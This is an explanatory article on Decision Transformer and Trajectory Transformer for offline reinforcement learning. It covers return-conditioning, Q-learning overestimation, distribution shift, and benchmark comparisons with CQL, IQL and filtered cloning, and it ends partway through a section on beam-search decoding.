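# Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer: sequence modelling for offline reinforcement learning and its distribution-shift problems

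## Background: learning from recorded trajectories, and the idea of asking for a return

Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer are two methods for learning to control systems such as a simulated robot or a video game character from recordings of earlier attempts. Both appeared in June 2021, and both train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to predict what comes next in a sequence of recorded behaviour, much as language models learn to predict text. Older methods for learning from recordings mostly estimate how much reward each possible action will bring, and these estimates are prone to a particular error when the learner cannot try anything out. Predicting sequences avoids much of this problem but has other failures, many of which occur when the model receives inputs that its training data do not cover.

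### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in a loop. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), and the agent takes an *action*, such as a torque at each motor. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a *reward*, a number that measures how well that step went. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

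The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. The *return-to-go* at time step $t$ counts only the rewards from that step to the last one, $T$:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

An episode of three steps with rewards 2, −1 and 4 has a return of 5. The return-to-go is 5 at the first step, 3 at the second and 4 at the third, where it rises because the penalty of −1 is no longer counted. Many algorithms also use a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, to make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same episode has a discounted return of 2 − 0.9 + 3.24 = 4.34.

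An agent ordinarily learns by acting, observing the reward and adjusting. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the algorithm instead receives a fixed set of recorded trajectories and must produce the best policy it can from them, with no new interaction. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. No clinic would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of the treatments physicians chose and what happened afterwards.

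The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions that ignores reward. It works well if an expert made the recordings, but with mixed or mediocre data it copies the mistakes too. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the behaviour policy, and one hope is that a policy could do so by joining good stretches of different trajectories. In the tutorial's example, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers may already have the data for a soup with onions and carrots.

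### Why Q-learning goes wrong on a fixed dataset

The usual way to improve on the behaviour policy is to learn a *Q-function*, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Given an accurate one, control is easy: take the action with the highest value. *Dynamic programming* computes these values step by step, from the estimated values of the states that come next, and *temporal-difference learning* does the same from sampled transitions. In Q-learning, a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ gives the training target

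$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The weak point is $a'$. The recording supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but $a'$ is whichever action currently has the highest estimate in $s'$, and it may never have been taken there. The network outputs a value for every action, including untried ones. Suppose the data contain two actions in $s'$, worth 5 and 6, and the network gives 9 to an untried third action whose true value is 1. The maximum is then 9, so the estimate for the preceding action becomes about 3 too high, and the next round of training carries this excess one step further back. This can happen even if the network's errors at untried actions are not biased upwards on average, because the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated.

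Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this down as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error of the Q-function after $k$ rounds and $\delta_k$ the error that round $k$ adds. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

The old error at the worst next action carries over, reduced only by a factor of $\gamma$, and new error is added to it. Training reduces $\delta_k$ where there are data, but nothing reduces it at untried actions. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot.

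Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed how bad this gets in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained one agent in the ordinary way on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and alongside it a second agent that used the same algorithm and data but never acted. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When the researchers instead used a million transitions from a trained expert, the passive agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. More data does not fix the problem either. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and got negative returns but enormous positive value estimates, whatever the size of the dataset.

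Q-learning does not always fail this way. Levine and colleagues point out that it produced an effective robot policy from about 500,000 logged grasping attempts, and that it has little trouble with data from uniformly random behaviour, which includes every action. But narrow datasets are common. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari data from a single behaviour policy per game, and they performed worse than that policy.

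One standard remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones, allowed small changes to them, and used the Q-function only to choose among these. But if the behaviour policy was random, a learned policy that must match its action frequencies will be random too, even where the data are good enough to learn a much better one. Kumar and colleagues therefore restricted the policy to actions that the behaviour policy took with more than some small probability, without constraining how often it takes each one.

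The other cure is pessimism: biasing the values of untried actions downwards so that maximising over actions no longer selects them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the learned policy would favour and raises those of recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine published in 2021, never evaluates the Q-function at an unrecorded action. It estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are, then clones recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Researchers most often compare the sequence models with CQL and IQL.

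### Turning the question around

In 2019 several researchers proposed dropping the Q-function. Every trajectory in a dataset, good or bad, shows how to get the return that it got. So one can train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state *and the return that followed*, and afterwards supply a high return as input. Instead of estimating which action gives the best return, the policy learns which action the behaviour policy took when a given return followed. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no maximum and no training targets that move as the estimates change. The approach is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*. The user supplies a *target return* at the start and subtracts each reward after receiving it. In the three-step episode above, a target of 5 becomes 3 after the first reward and 4 after the second.

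*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced the name upside-down reinforcement learning for this idea, because reward is an input to the network instead of an output. The inputs are commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any two time steps in a recording give an example of a fulfilled command, so a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples.

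A companion paper made this precise. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, defined a behaviour function, the probability that the first action was $a$ given that return $d^r$ followed within $d^h$ steps. For a small dataset it is just a ratio of counts:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that begin with $a$. In their toy example, action $a_1$ in the starting state gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of $-1$, while action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A request for 2 in one step gives $a_1$, a request for 1 in one step gives $a_2$, and a request for 1 in two steps gives $a_1$ again. In larger problems most combinations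 of state, return and horizon never occur in the data, so a neural network replaces the table and generalises to the missing ones.

Their agents learned online. They began with random episodes, trained on the best ones so far, asked for returns a little above those, and stored each new episode with the return it actually achieved. The requested return did influence behaviour. On LunarLander, a simple landing game, requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98. The method also worked when the researchers withheld all reward until the last step of an episode, a change that made the standard algorithms unstable or very slow. A return-to-go label includes a late reward at every earlier step, whereas temporal-difference learning has to pass it back through a chain of estimates.

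Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm independently and derived it from a constrained problem: maximise the return while staying close to the trajectories of the policy $\mu$ that collected the data. The solution splits into two parts, for trajectories $\tau$ and returns $Z$:

$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

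The left-hand part is plain supervised learning on all the data. The right-hand part determines which returns to request. It weights each return in proportion to how often it occurs in the data and favours high returns, more strongly when the constant $\beta$ is smaller. A return that never occurs has $p_\mu(Z) = 0$ and keeps probability zero, so the derivation does not justify requesting returns beyond those in the data. Whether a policy will achieve such returns depends entirely on how the network generalises, and the paper concluded that it sometimes might and sometimes might not.

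In an early offline test in the same paper, the return-conditioned version did only about as well as behavioural cloning on a million transitions from a partly trained policy. Conditioning on the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than the average for its state, worked better but again required a learned value function. Both 2019 teams also had trouble getting the network to use the target at all. Appending it to the state worked poorly, so they had to build networks in which the target multiplies the internal signals. These networks were small and had no memory of earlier steps. The 2023 survey *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that upside-down reinforcement learning has had most of its success with transformers on offline data.

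### Five kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. An input outside what the training data cover is *out-of-distribution*. Papers on offline reinforcement learning use these terms for several different problems, and a method can be unaffected by one but quite vulnerable to another.

Unseen actions cause errors in the Q-function above during training, through the maximum in its target. Return-conditioned supervised learning is attractive mainly because it has no such maximum.

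*States reached through a policy's own errors* cause problems at deployment for cloned and return-conditioned policies as much as for Q-learning. A small mistake takes the agent slightly off the recorded paths, where another mistake is more likely. Levine and colleagues give the standard bound. If a policy is trained on correct actions in every recorded state and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on such states, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If it is also trained on correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

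*Target returns absent from the data* can arise only when the user supplies a return. For example, the user might ask for 80 when the best recorded episode earned 50.

*State and target pairs never seen together* are harder to notice, because the state and the target may each be common in the data. For example, a return-to-go of 40 may appear in hundreds of trajectories, but never from the state the agent reaches after stumbling. Subtracting rewards from the target can produce such pairs even when the user's request was reasonable. Srivastava and colleagues ran into a version of this on LunarLander, where a negative reward raises the remaining target, sometimes to a value that no state allows, so they capped the target during evaluation.

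Some policies learn offline first and then continue learning by acting. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) note in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this order is appealing because a policy trained offline is probably safer and cheaper to run than a random one. But the new trajectories come from the learned policy rather than the behaviour policy, so the mixture of data on which the model trains keeps changing. For a return-conditioned model, the targets change too, since the model often achieves a different return from the one the user requested.

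### Causal transformers

The 2021 methods replaced the small networks of 2019 with a *causal transformer*, which takes a sequence of *tokens* and turns each one into a vector. In every attention layer, token $i$ produces three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values, and the weight on token $j$ grows with the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$. The causal mask limits the average to positions up to $i$, so no output depends on later tokens, and the network can learn to predict the next token at all positions of a sequence at once. In use, it generates a token, appends it to the sequence and processes the longer sequence. The *context length* is the number of past time steps it can take into account. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses three tokens for each time step, and Trajectory Transformer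 uses one for every feature of the state and action.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most results in this field use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its best-known tasks are set in a physics simulator, where robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker earn reward mainly for moving forward. Each robot has several datasets. As Chen and colleagues describe them, *medium* contains a million steps from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. *Medium-replay* contains everything an agent experienced while learning to reach that level, including its poor early attempts. *Medium-expert* combines a million medium steps with a million expert ones.

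To make robots comparable, researchers report a *normalised score*, on which a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

If a random policy earned 20 and the expert 3,220, a return of 1,620 would score 50. How good a score is depends on the data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, behavioural cloning on the medium datasets scored 43 on HalfCheetah, 64 on Hopper and 77 on Walker, so a score of 75 is a real improvement on the data in HalfCheetah and Hopper but not in Walker.

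In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, and it gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. In the larger mazes, the recordings show the robot walking between many other pairs of points, so a policy often has to join pieces of several trajectories to reach the test goal, which researchers call *stitching*. Because the only reward is at the goal, the normalised score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

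## June 2021: Decision Transformer, with three tokens per time step

Decision Transformer is return-conditioned supervised learning with a causal transformer as the policy. Chen and colleagues took a small version of GPT, the architecture behind OpenAI's language models, and changed little apart from its input and output layers. The model receives the last 20 to 50 steps of the episode and the return still wanted at each step, whereas the networks of 2019 received one state and one command.

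### From a trajectory to a sequence

A recording lists states, actions and rewards, but past rewards are of little use for choosing an action that should bring a high return from now on. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the return-to-go and placed it in front of the state and action of its time step, so that each step becomes a triple:

$$(\hat R_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

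The triples follow one another in a single sequence, and the model has already received $\hat R_t$ and $s_t$ when it predicts $a_t$. The three-step episode with rewards 2, −1 and 4 becomes the nine tokens 5, $s_1$, $a_1$, 3, $s_2$, $a_2$, 4, $s_3$, $a_3$.

Each kind of token has its own linear layer, which turns the raw input into a vector of 128 numbers. Hopper's state consists of 11 numbers and a return-to-go is a single number, but both come out at the same length and can enter the same network. For Atari games, where the state is a stack of screen images, a small convolutional network does this job. The model also learns a vector $e_t$ for every time step of an episode and adds it to all three tokens of that step. Leaving out a routine rescaling, the inputs are

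$$x_t^{R} = W_R \hat R_t + e_t, \qquad x_t^{s} = W_s s_t + e_t, \qquad x_t^{a} = W_a a_t + e_t$$

A language model normally gives each position in the sequence its own vector. In Decision Transformer, the vector instead marks the time in the episode, which the model needs because it receives only the last $K$ steps, where $K$ is the context length. In Hopper, an expert earns roughly 3,600 over 1,000 steps, so a return-to-go of 1,800 is easy to reach with 900 steps left and impossible with 100 left. The state does not show how many steps are left. Upside-down reinforcement learning solved the same problem by including a time horizon in the command.

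The transformer produces an output at every position, but training uses only the outputs at the state tokens, which should match the recorded actions. For continuous actions such as torques, the loss is the squared error averaged over the steps in the window:

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t} \lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

Suppose the recorded torques in the short episode are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, and the model predicts 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0, so the loss is their mean, about 0.033. Minimising squared error pushes predictions towards the average of the recorded actions. If recordings with identical inputs contain a torque of −1 half the time and +1 the other half, the best prediction is 0, which the behaviour policy never chose. For Atari's discrete actions, the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded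 action. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39.

Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns-to-go, but this did not improve its scores. The standard version is therefore a policy that chooses actions based on recent history, and it is not trained to predict what the environment will do next.

The models were small. The locomotion models had three layers, one attention head and a context length of 20, and training took 100,000 gradient steps. The Atari models had six layers, eight heads and a context length of 30, or 50 for Pong.

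### Acting on a target return

At test time there is no recording to supply the return-to-go, so the user chooses a target return. If the target is 5 in the same small environment, the model receives 5 and $s_1$ and outputs a torque of 0.4. The environment gives a reward of 1, less than the 2 in the recording, and moves to a state $s_2'$ that may not be in the data. The program subtracts the reward from the target, leaving 4, and the model now receives 5, $s_1$, 0.4, 4, $s_2'$.

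The second action earns −1, so the target goes back up to 5. With a context length of 2, the program now discards the three tokens of the first step, and the model receives 4, $s_2'$, $a_2$, 5, $s_3'$. If the third action earns 3, the episode ends with a return of 3 and a remaining target of 2, which is the amount by which the return falls short of the initial target.

This procedure does not guarantee that the agent reaches the target return, and after a poor start the remaining target can stay high as the episode nears its end. Chen and colleagues chose targets near expert level for Hopper (3,600) and Walker (5,000). For HalfCheetah, they found that a target of 6,000, half of expert level, worked better because its datasets contain relatively low returns. For Atari, they used either the best return in the data or about five times that. When they varied the target, the obtained return rose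 with it on every task.

### The argument that no pessimism is needed

Decision Transformer uses neither CQL's pessimism nor an explicit constraint on its policy. Chen and colleagues conjectured that it can do without them because it doesn't optimise a policy against a learned function. Value-based methods do, which leads them to exploit and amplify that function's errors.

This is an accurate account of training, but the method is still constrained. Its loss is a behavioural cloning loss on every recorded action, so it consists entirely of the pull towards the data that other methods add as an extra term. The target return can also reintroduce optimism, because the user can set it as high as they like.

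A method can avoid actions absent from the dataset without giving up dynamic programming, as IQL showed four months later. The conjecture explains why a sequence model can work without pessimism, but it does not settle whether such a model works better than a well-designed value-based method.

### Locomotion: an average of 74.7, and two averages for CQL

The main test used the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine datasets, with three training runs on each. Chen and colleagues reported averages of 63.9 for CQL and about 48 for plain behavioural cloning. They also made three datasets for Reacher, a simulated arm that gets reward only at a goal. Decision Transformer scored 89.1, 51.2 and 18.0 on these, against 30.6, 26.0 and 19.0 for CQL.

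The 11-point gap to CQL is an artefact of comparing scores from different versions of the D4RL datasets. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that Chen's team ran Decision Transformer on version 2 but copied CQL's scores from the original CQL paper, which used version 0, where scores are generally lower. Janner, Li and Levine (2021) took their CQL scores from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine for *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, the paper that introduced Trajectory Transformer. They list 77.6 for CQL and the same 74.7 for Decision Transformer.

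In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) ran their algorithm, TD3+BC, with the same settings on versions 0 and 2 of the datasets. TD3+BC learns a Q-function and adds a cloning term to the policy's objective. From version 0 to version 2, its score rose from 25.2 to 81.8 on Walker medium-replay but fell from 99.5 to 59.3 on Hopper medium.

The table below gives averages over the three robots. The first CQL row comes from the Decision Transformer paper, and the other scores are the ones Kostrikov and colleagues list for version 2.

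| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| CQL, version 0 | 60.5 | 40.5 | 90.7 | 63.9 |
| CQL, version 2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 101.9 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 64.0 | 70.9 | 95.9 | 76.9 |
| TD3+BC | 63.8 | 62.4 | 99.6 | 75.3 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 | 74.0 |
| Cloning everything | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 51.9 |

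Most of CQL's gain comes from two datasets, Hopper and Walker medium-replay, where its scores rose from 48.6 to 95.0 and from 26.7 to 77.2. Decision Transformer beats CQL on five of the nine datasets with the old scores and on three with the new ones. It seems to have been roughly level with the good value-based methods of 2021 and slightly behind the best of them.

Decision Transformer was also slower to train than IQL and TD3+BC. Kostrikov and colleagues measured 960 minutes of training for the original Decision Transformer code and 20 minutes for IQL, although they had written their own code for speed. Fujimoto and Gu found that Decision Transformer took more than twice as long as TD3+BC, even with a tenth as many training steps.

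*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still repeats the outdated comparison, giving average scores of 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 54.2 for CQL. The CQL average uses the version 0 scores and includes the three Reacher datasets, which the Decision Transformer average leaves out. Over the same twelve datasets, Decision Transformer averages 69.2.

### Atari, and the value of a longer context

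Atari is a harder test of sequence modelling because the inputs are images and an action's effect can appear much later. For each game, Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of the experience of an agent that had learned the game online, or 500,000 of 50 million transitions. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Same transformer without returns |
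|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Breakout result is less decisive than it looks. A random player scores 2 points there and the gamer 30, so Decision Transformer's raw lead over CQL, 76.9 to 61.1, becomes 56 points on the normalised scale. Its three training runs also varied widely, with a spread of ±97.5 on that scale. On Qbert, CQL played at the gamer's level, while Decision Transformer reached less than a sixth of it. On Seaquest, neither method learned much.

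The last column shows the same network trained without returns. Adding them helps considerably on Breakout, somewhat on Pong, and not at all on Qbert.

Shortening the context to a single step cut the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5, while Qbert hardly changed. The drops are surprising because each Atari state already contains several frames, which should normally be enough to choose an action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model work out which policy produced the data. The recordings come from an agent at many stages of training, and a few dozen recent actions are good evidence of its skill and habits.

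### Rewards that arrive late

Two experiments tested whether return-to-go labels help when the reward comes late. In Key-to-Door, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 only if the agent picked up the key. The training data came from random actions, and the context covered the whole episode.

With 10,000 recorded episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. With 1,000 episodes, the figures were 71.8% and 13.1%. Behavioural cloning on only the successful episodes did about as well as Decision Transformer, at 95.1% and 69.9%. The improvement came from knowing how each episode ended, which did not require a transformer.

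In the same environment, Chen and colleagues trained a variant that also predicts the return. Its estimate of success changed during the episode, and its attention weights were concentrated on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

The other experiment modified the Hopper datasets by moving each trajectory's total reward to its last step and setting all other rewards to zero. Decision Transformer's scores fell only a little, for example from 82.7 to 78.5 on medium-replay. CQL fell from 48.6 to 2.0 on medium-replay, to 9.0 on medium-expert and to 5.2 on medium.

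*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) did not reproduce CQL's collapse to 2.0. On Hopper medium-replay, with rewards delayed in the same way, the paper reports 83.1 for CQL and 71.6 for Decision Transformer. CQL still suffers badly on the other robots. On Walker it scored between 19 and 29 on all three datasets, where Decision Transformer scored 65 or more. How much delayed rewards hurt CQL therefore depends on the robot and the set-up.

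The modification is also somewhat unfair to value methods, because the last reward now equals the sum of everything earned on the way. That sum depends on the whole history, so no function of the current state and action can predict it exactly. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues raise this problem about their own version of the test in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023).

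### Is it only cloning the best trajectories?

Asking Decision Transformer for a high return might have the same effect as discarding the bad trajectories and imitating the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this with *percentile behavioural cloning*, which clones only the top X% of time steps, ranked by episode return. They compared it with Decision Transformer on the medium and medium-replay datasets, including Reacher.

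Cloning the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7, while cloning the top 25%, the top 40% and all of it averaged 52.7, 49.4 and 39.5. The printed average for Decision Transformer is 56.1, but the eight scores in the table average 54.9. The comparison leaves out the medium-expert data, where the case for cloning is even stronger. In the scores that Kostrikov and colleagues list for that data, cloning the top 10% beats Decision Transformer on all three robots. The charge is therefore largely correct on these tasks.

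"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" argues that percentile cloning is unrealistic, because finding the best percentage of trajectories to imitate requires trying policies in the environment. But a fixed 10% works well on almost all the locomotion tasks. Decision Transformer also has a setting to choose, the target return, which differs from task to task.

The Atari results make a better case for Decision Transformer. Cloning the top 10% scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, against 267.5 and 106.1 for Decision Transformer, and in most games the cloned policy improved as it was trained on more of the data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, which makes discarding any of it harmful. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because cloning does well on a tenth of a medium-replay dataset, which is at most 40,000 steps, while a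 tenth of the Atari data is 50,000. Learning to interpret images probably takes many more examples than learning from a short list of joint positions, and bad episodes are as useful for that as good ones.

### Does it need a transformer?

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) replaced the transformer with a feedforward network in *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. The network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and no memory of earlier time steps. Its input is the current state and the desired outcome, which is either a goal to reach or the average reward to earn over the rest of the episode.

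Over twelve locomotion datasets (the usual nine plus three of random behaviour), the return-conditioned network averaged 54.7 and Decision Transformer 57.0. Cloning the top 10% averaged 56.2, and CQL scored highest, at 63.0. On these tasks, methods without attention or history can score almost as high as Decision Transformer.

This was surprising because both 2019 teams had found that attaching the target to the state worked poorly. Emmons and colleagues attributed the difference to network capacity. A return-conditioned policy has to represent the behaviour that matches every lower return as well as good behaviour, so it needs a larger network than a policy that only has to represent good behaviour. Depending on the dataset, it may also need dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

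These settings are hard to choose offline. In Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has to do several chores in a row, configurations with nearly identical error on held-out data earned returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

The choice of conditioning input mattered more than the architecture. In the kitchen tasks, a network conditioned on the goal state averaged 54.0, compared with 1.0 for one conditioned on a return. A goal carries far more information about what to do than a return does, but supplying a goal assumes that the user knows how the reward is defined.

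Emmons and colleagues also looked at how their network responds to the target. On Walker medium-expert, which combines trajectories from a mediocre policy and an expert one, a target of 100 gave a score of about 70 and a target of 110 gave about 105. No target they tried gave a score between the two groups. The network had in effect learned to select one of two sets of demonstrations. That supports the filtering interpretation, at least for a network without memory on data with two clear levels of skill.

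### When each method wins

Bhargava and colleagues, at Meta AI, compared Decision Transformer, CQL and behavioural cloning while changing one property of the data or task at a time. With ordinary rewards on the nine locomotion datasets, CQL averaged 83.6, Decision Transformer 77.5 and cloning 38.7. With all reward moved to the last step, CQL fell to 40.8 and Decision Transformer only to 76.6. They also tested two tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark of robot arm manipulation, using data of mixed quality from partly trained agents. Decision Transformer succeeded in about 90% of attempts whether the reward was dense or sparse. CQL succeeded in about a third and cloning in 57%.

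They also sorted the trajectories by return and trained on different shares of them. CQL reached its best score with about the top 5%, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never Decision Transformer's, presumably because the return labels let it distinguish good behaviour from bad. Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning did better on long tasks and human demonstrations. CQL was the best choice when the environment was highly random and the data was poor. On Atari, five times as much data raised Decision Transformer's average score 2.5-fold.

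These results suggested that Decision Transformer was most useful with sparse rewards and low-quality data. In 2025, Omori and colleagues revisited those settings with a baseline that the Meta study had left out. They kept the top 10% of trajectories, or only the successful ones in tasks scored purely on success, and cloned those with a small feedforward network. On the locomotion data with delayed rewards, this beat Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. On the two Robomimic tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time, against 86% for Decision Transformer. It also trained about three times faster.

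Their explanation is that if all the reward comes at the end, every step of a trajectory has the same return-to-go, so the label can only mark the whole trajectory as good or bad. Filtering trajectories by return uses the same information with less computation. If the current state also contains everything relevant to the next action, the history adds nothing.

The margins are small, though. The 2.8-point difference in locomotion is less than either method's reported spread of about 6, and much of it comes from Hopper medium-replay. A Decision Transformer trained only on the filtered locomotion data did worse than the full model, averaging 72.9, so the full model does seem to benefit from the poor trajectories. Omori and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer is hardly ever preferable for robot tasks whose input is a list of positions and speeds. They did not test image inputs, for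 which the Atari results favour Decision Transformer over filtered cloning.

By 2026, researchers mostly use the original model as a reference point. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) lists it as one of 18 baselines, several of which are modified Decision Transformers. The D4RL locomotion benchmark has become a poor way to tell methods apart. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) already described its scores as saturated, but according to *Minari* (2026), a project that regenerates such datasets with maintained software, D4RL is still the default. On Minari's Hopper medium data, behavioural cloning scores 94.5, and all six methods in the comparison, including CQL and IQL, score between 94.0 and 96.4.

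## June 2021: Trajectory Transformer, with one token per feature

Janner and colleagues trained Trajectory Transformer to predict every number in a recorded trajectory, including states and rewards. At test time, their program uses the model to generate possible futures, picks a promising one and carries out its first action. Decision Transformer needs a target return from its user and does not predict where an action will lead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Trajectory Transformer as closer to a learned simulator with a planner, and Decision Transformer as closer to a conditional policy.

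### From measurements to bins

A language model chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, but joint angles and torques are continuous. Janner and colleagues therefore divided the range of each state feature and each action feature into 100 bins and replaced every number with the index of its bin. They did the same with the reward and the return-to-go. If the state has $N$ features and the action has $M$, one time step becomes

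$$(s_t^1, \dots, s_t^N,\; a_t^1, \dots, a_t^M,\; r_t,\; R_t)$$

This makes 16 tokens per step for Hopper, where Decision Transformer uses three.

The paper tests two ways of placing the bins. *Uniform* bins all have the same width, which is the feature's range in the data divided by 100. *Quantile* bins each contain 1% of the recorded values. Suppose all but one of 10,000 measurements of a joint's velocity range from −1 to 1, and the other is 99. Uniform bins are then 1 unit wide, so nearly all the data fall into two bins and 97 bins stay empty. Quantile bins hold 100 measurements each and give fine resolution between −1 and 1, but the top bin stretches from just below 1 to 99. The advantage of uniform bins is that equal steps in bin number mean equal steps in the physical quantity.

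### A loss on every token

The network is a small GPT-style transformer with four layers and four attention heads. Training maximises the log-probability of each recorded token given all the recorded tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(s_t^i \mid s_t^{<i}, \tau_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P_\theta(a_t^j \mid a_t^{<j}, s_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log P_\theta(r_t \mid a_t, s_t, \tau_{<t}) \Big)$$

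Here $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$, and $s_t^{<i}$ is the state features before feature $i$ in the same step. The version used for offline reinforcement learning adds a matching term for the return-to-go. For example, if a step has one state feature, one action feature and a reward, and the model gives the recorded bins probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the step contributes ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8, or about −2.30.

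A loss on actions alone would keep only the middle term. Prudencio and colleagues point out that the main difference in training between the two 2021 methods is that Decision Transformer minimises only the error of its predicted actions. In Hopper, 11 of Trajectory Transformer's 16 terms per step concern the state and three concern the action, so most of the training signal is about how the robot moves. Chen and colleagues had found no benefit from training Decision Transformer to predict states too, but it does not use predicted states at test time, whereas a planner needs them.

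Bins also let the model represent conflicting actions in the data. If half the actions have a torque of −1 and half +1, the model can give each a probability of one half and sample one or the other, whereas Decision Transformer, trained with squared error, would predict the average, 0. Because Trajectory Transformer predicts action features one after another, it can also learn that a torque of −1 at the hip goes with +1 at the knee.

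### Decoding: imitation, goals and rewards

A separate search procedure turns the trained model's probabilities into behaviour. Janner and colleagues used *beam search*, a method language researchers had long used to find likely sentences. At each step, the search extends every candidate sequence by every possible next token and keeps only the $B$ best results, where $B$ is the *beam width*. *Beam Search Description*, a web page that accompanied the paper, gives an example with a width of 256. The first token produces only 100 candidates, so the search keeps them all, but the second produces 10,000, and the search keeps only the best 256.

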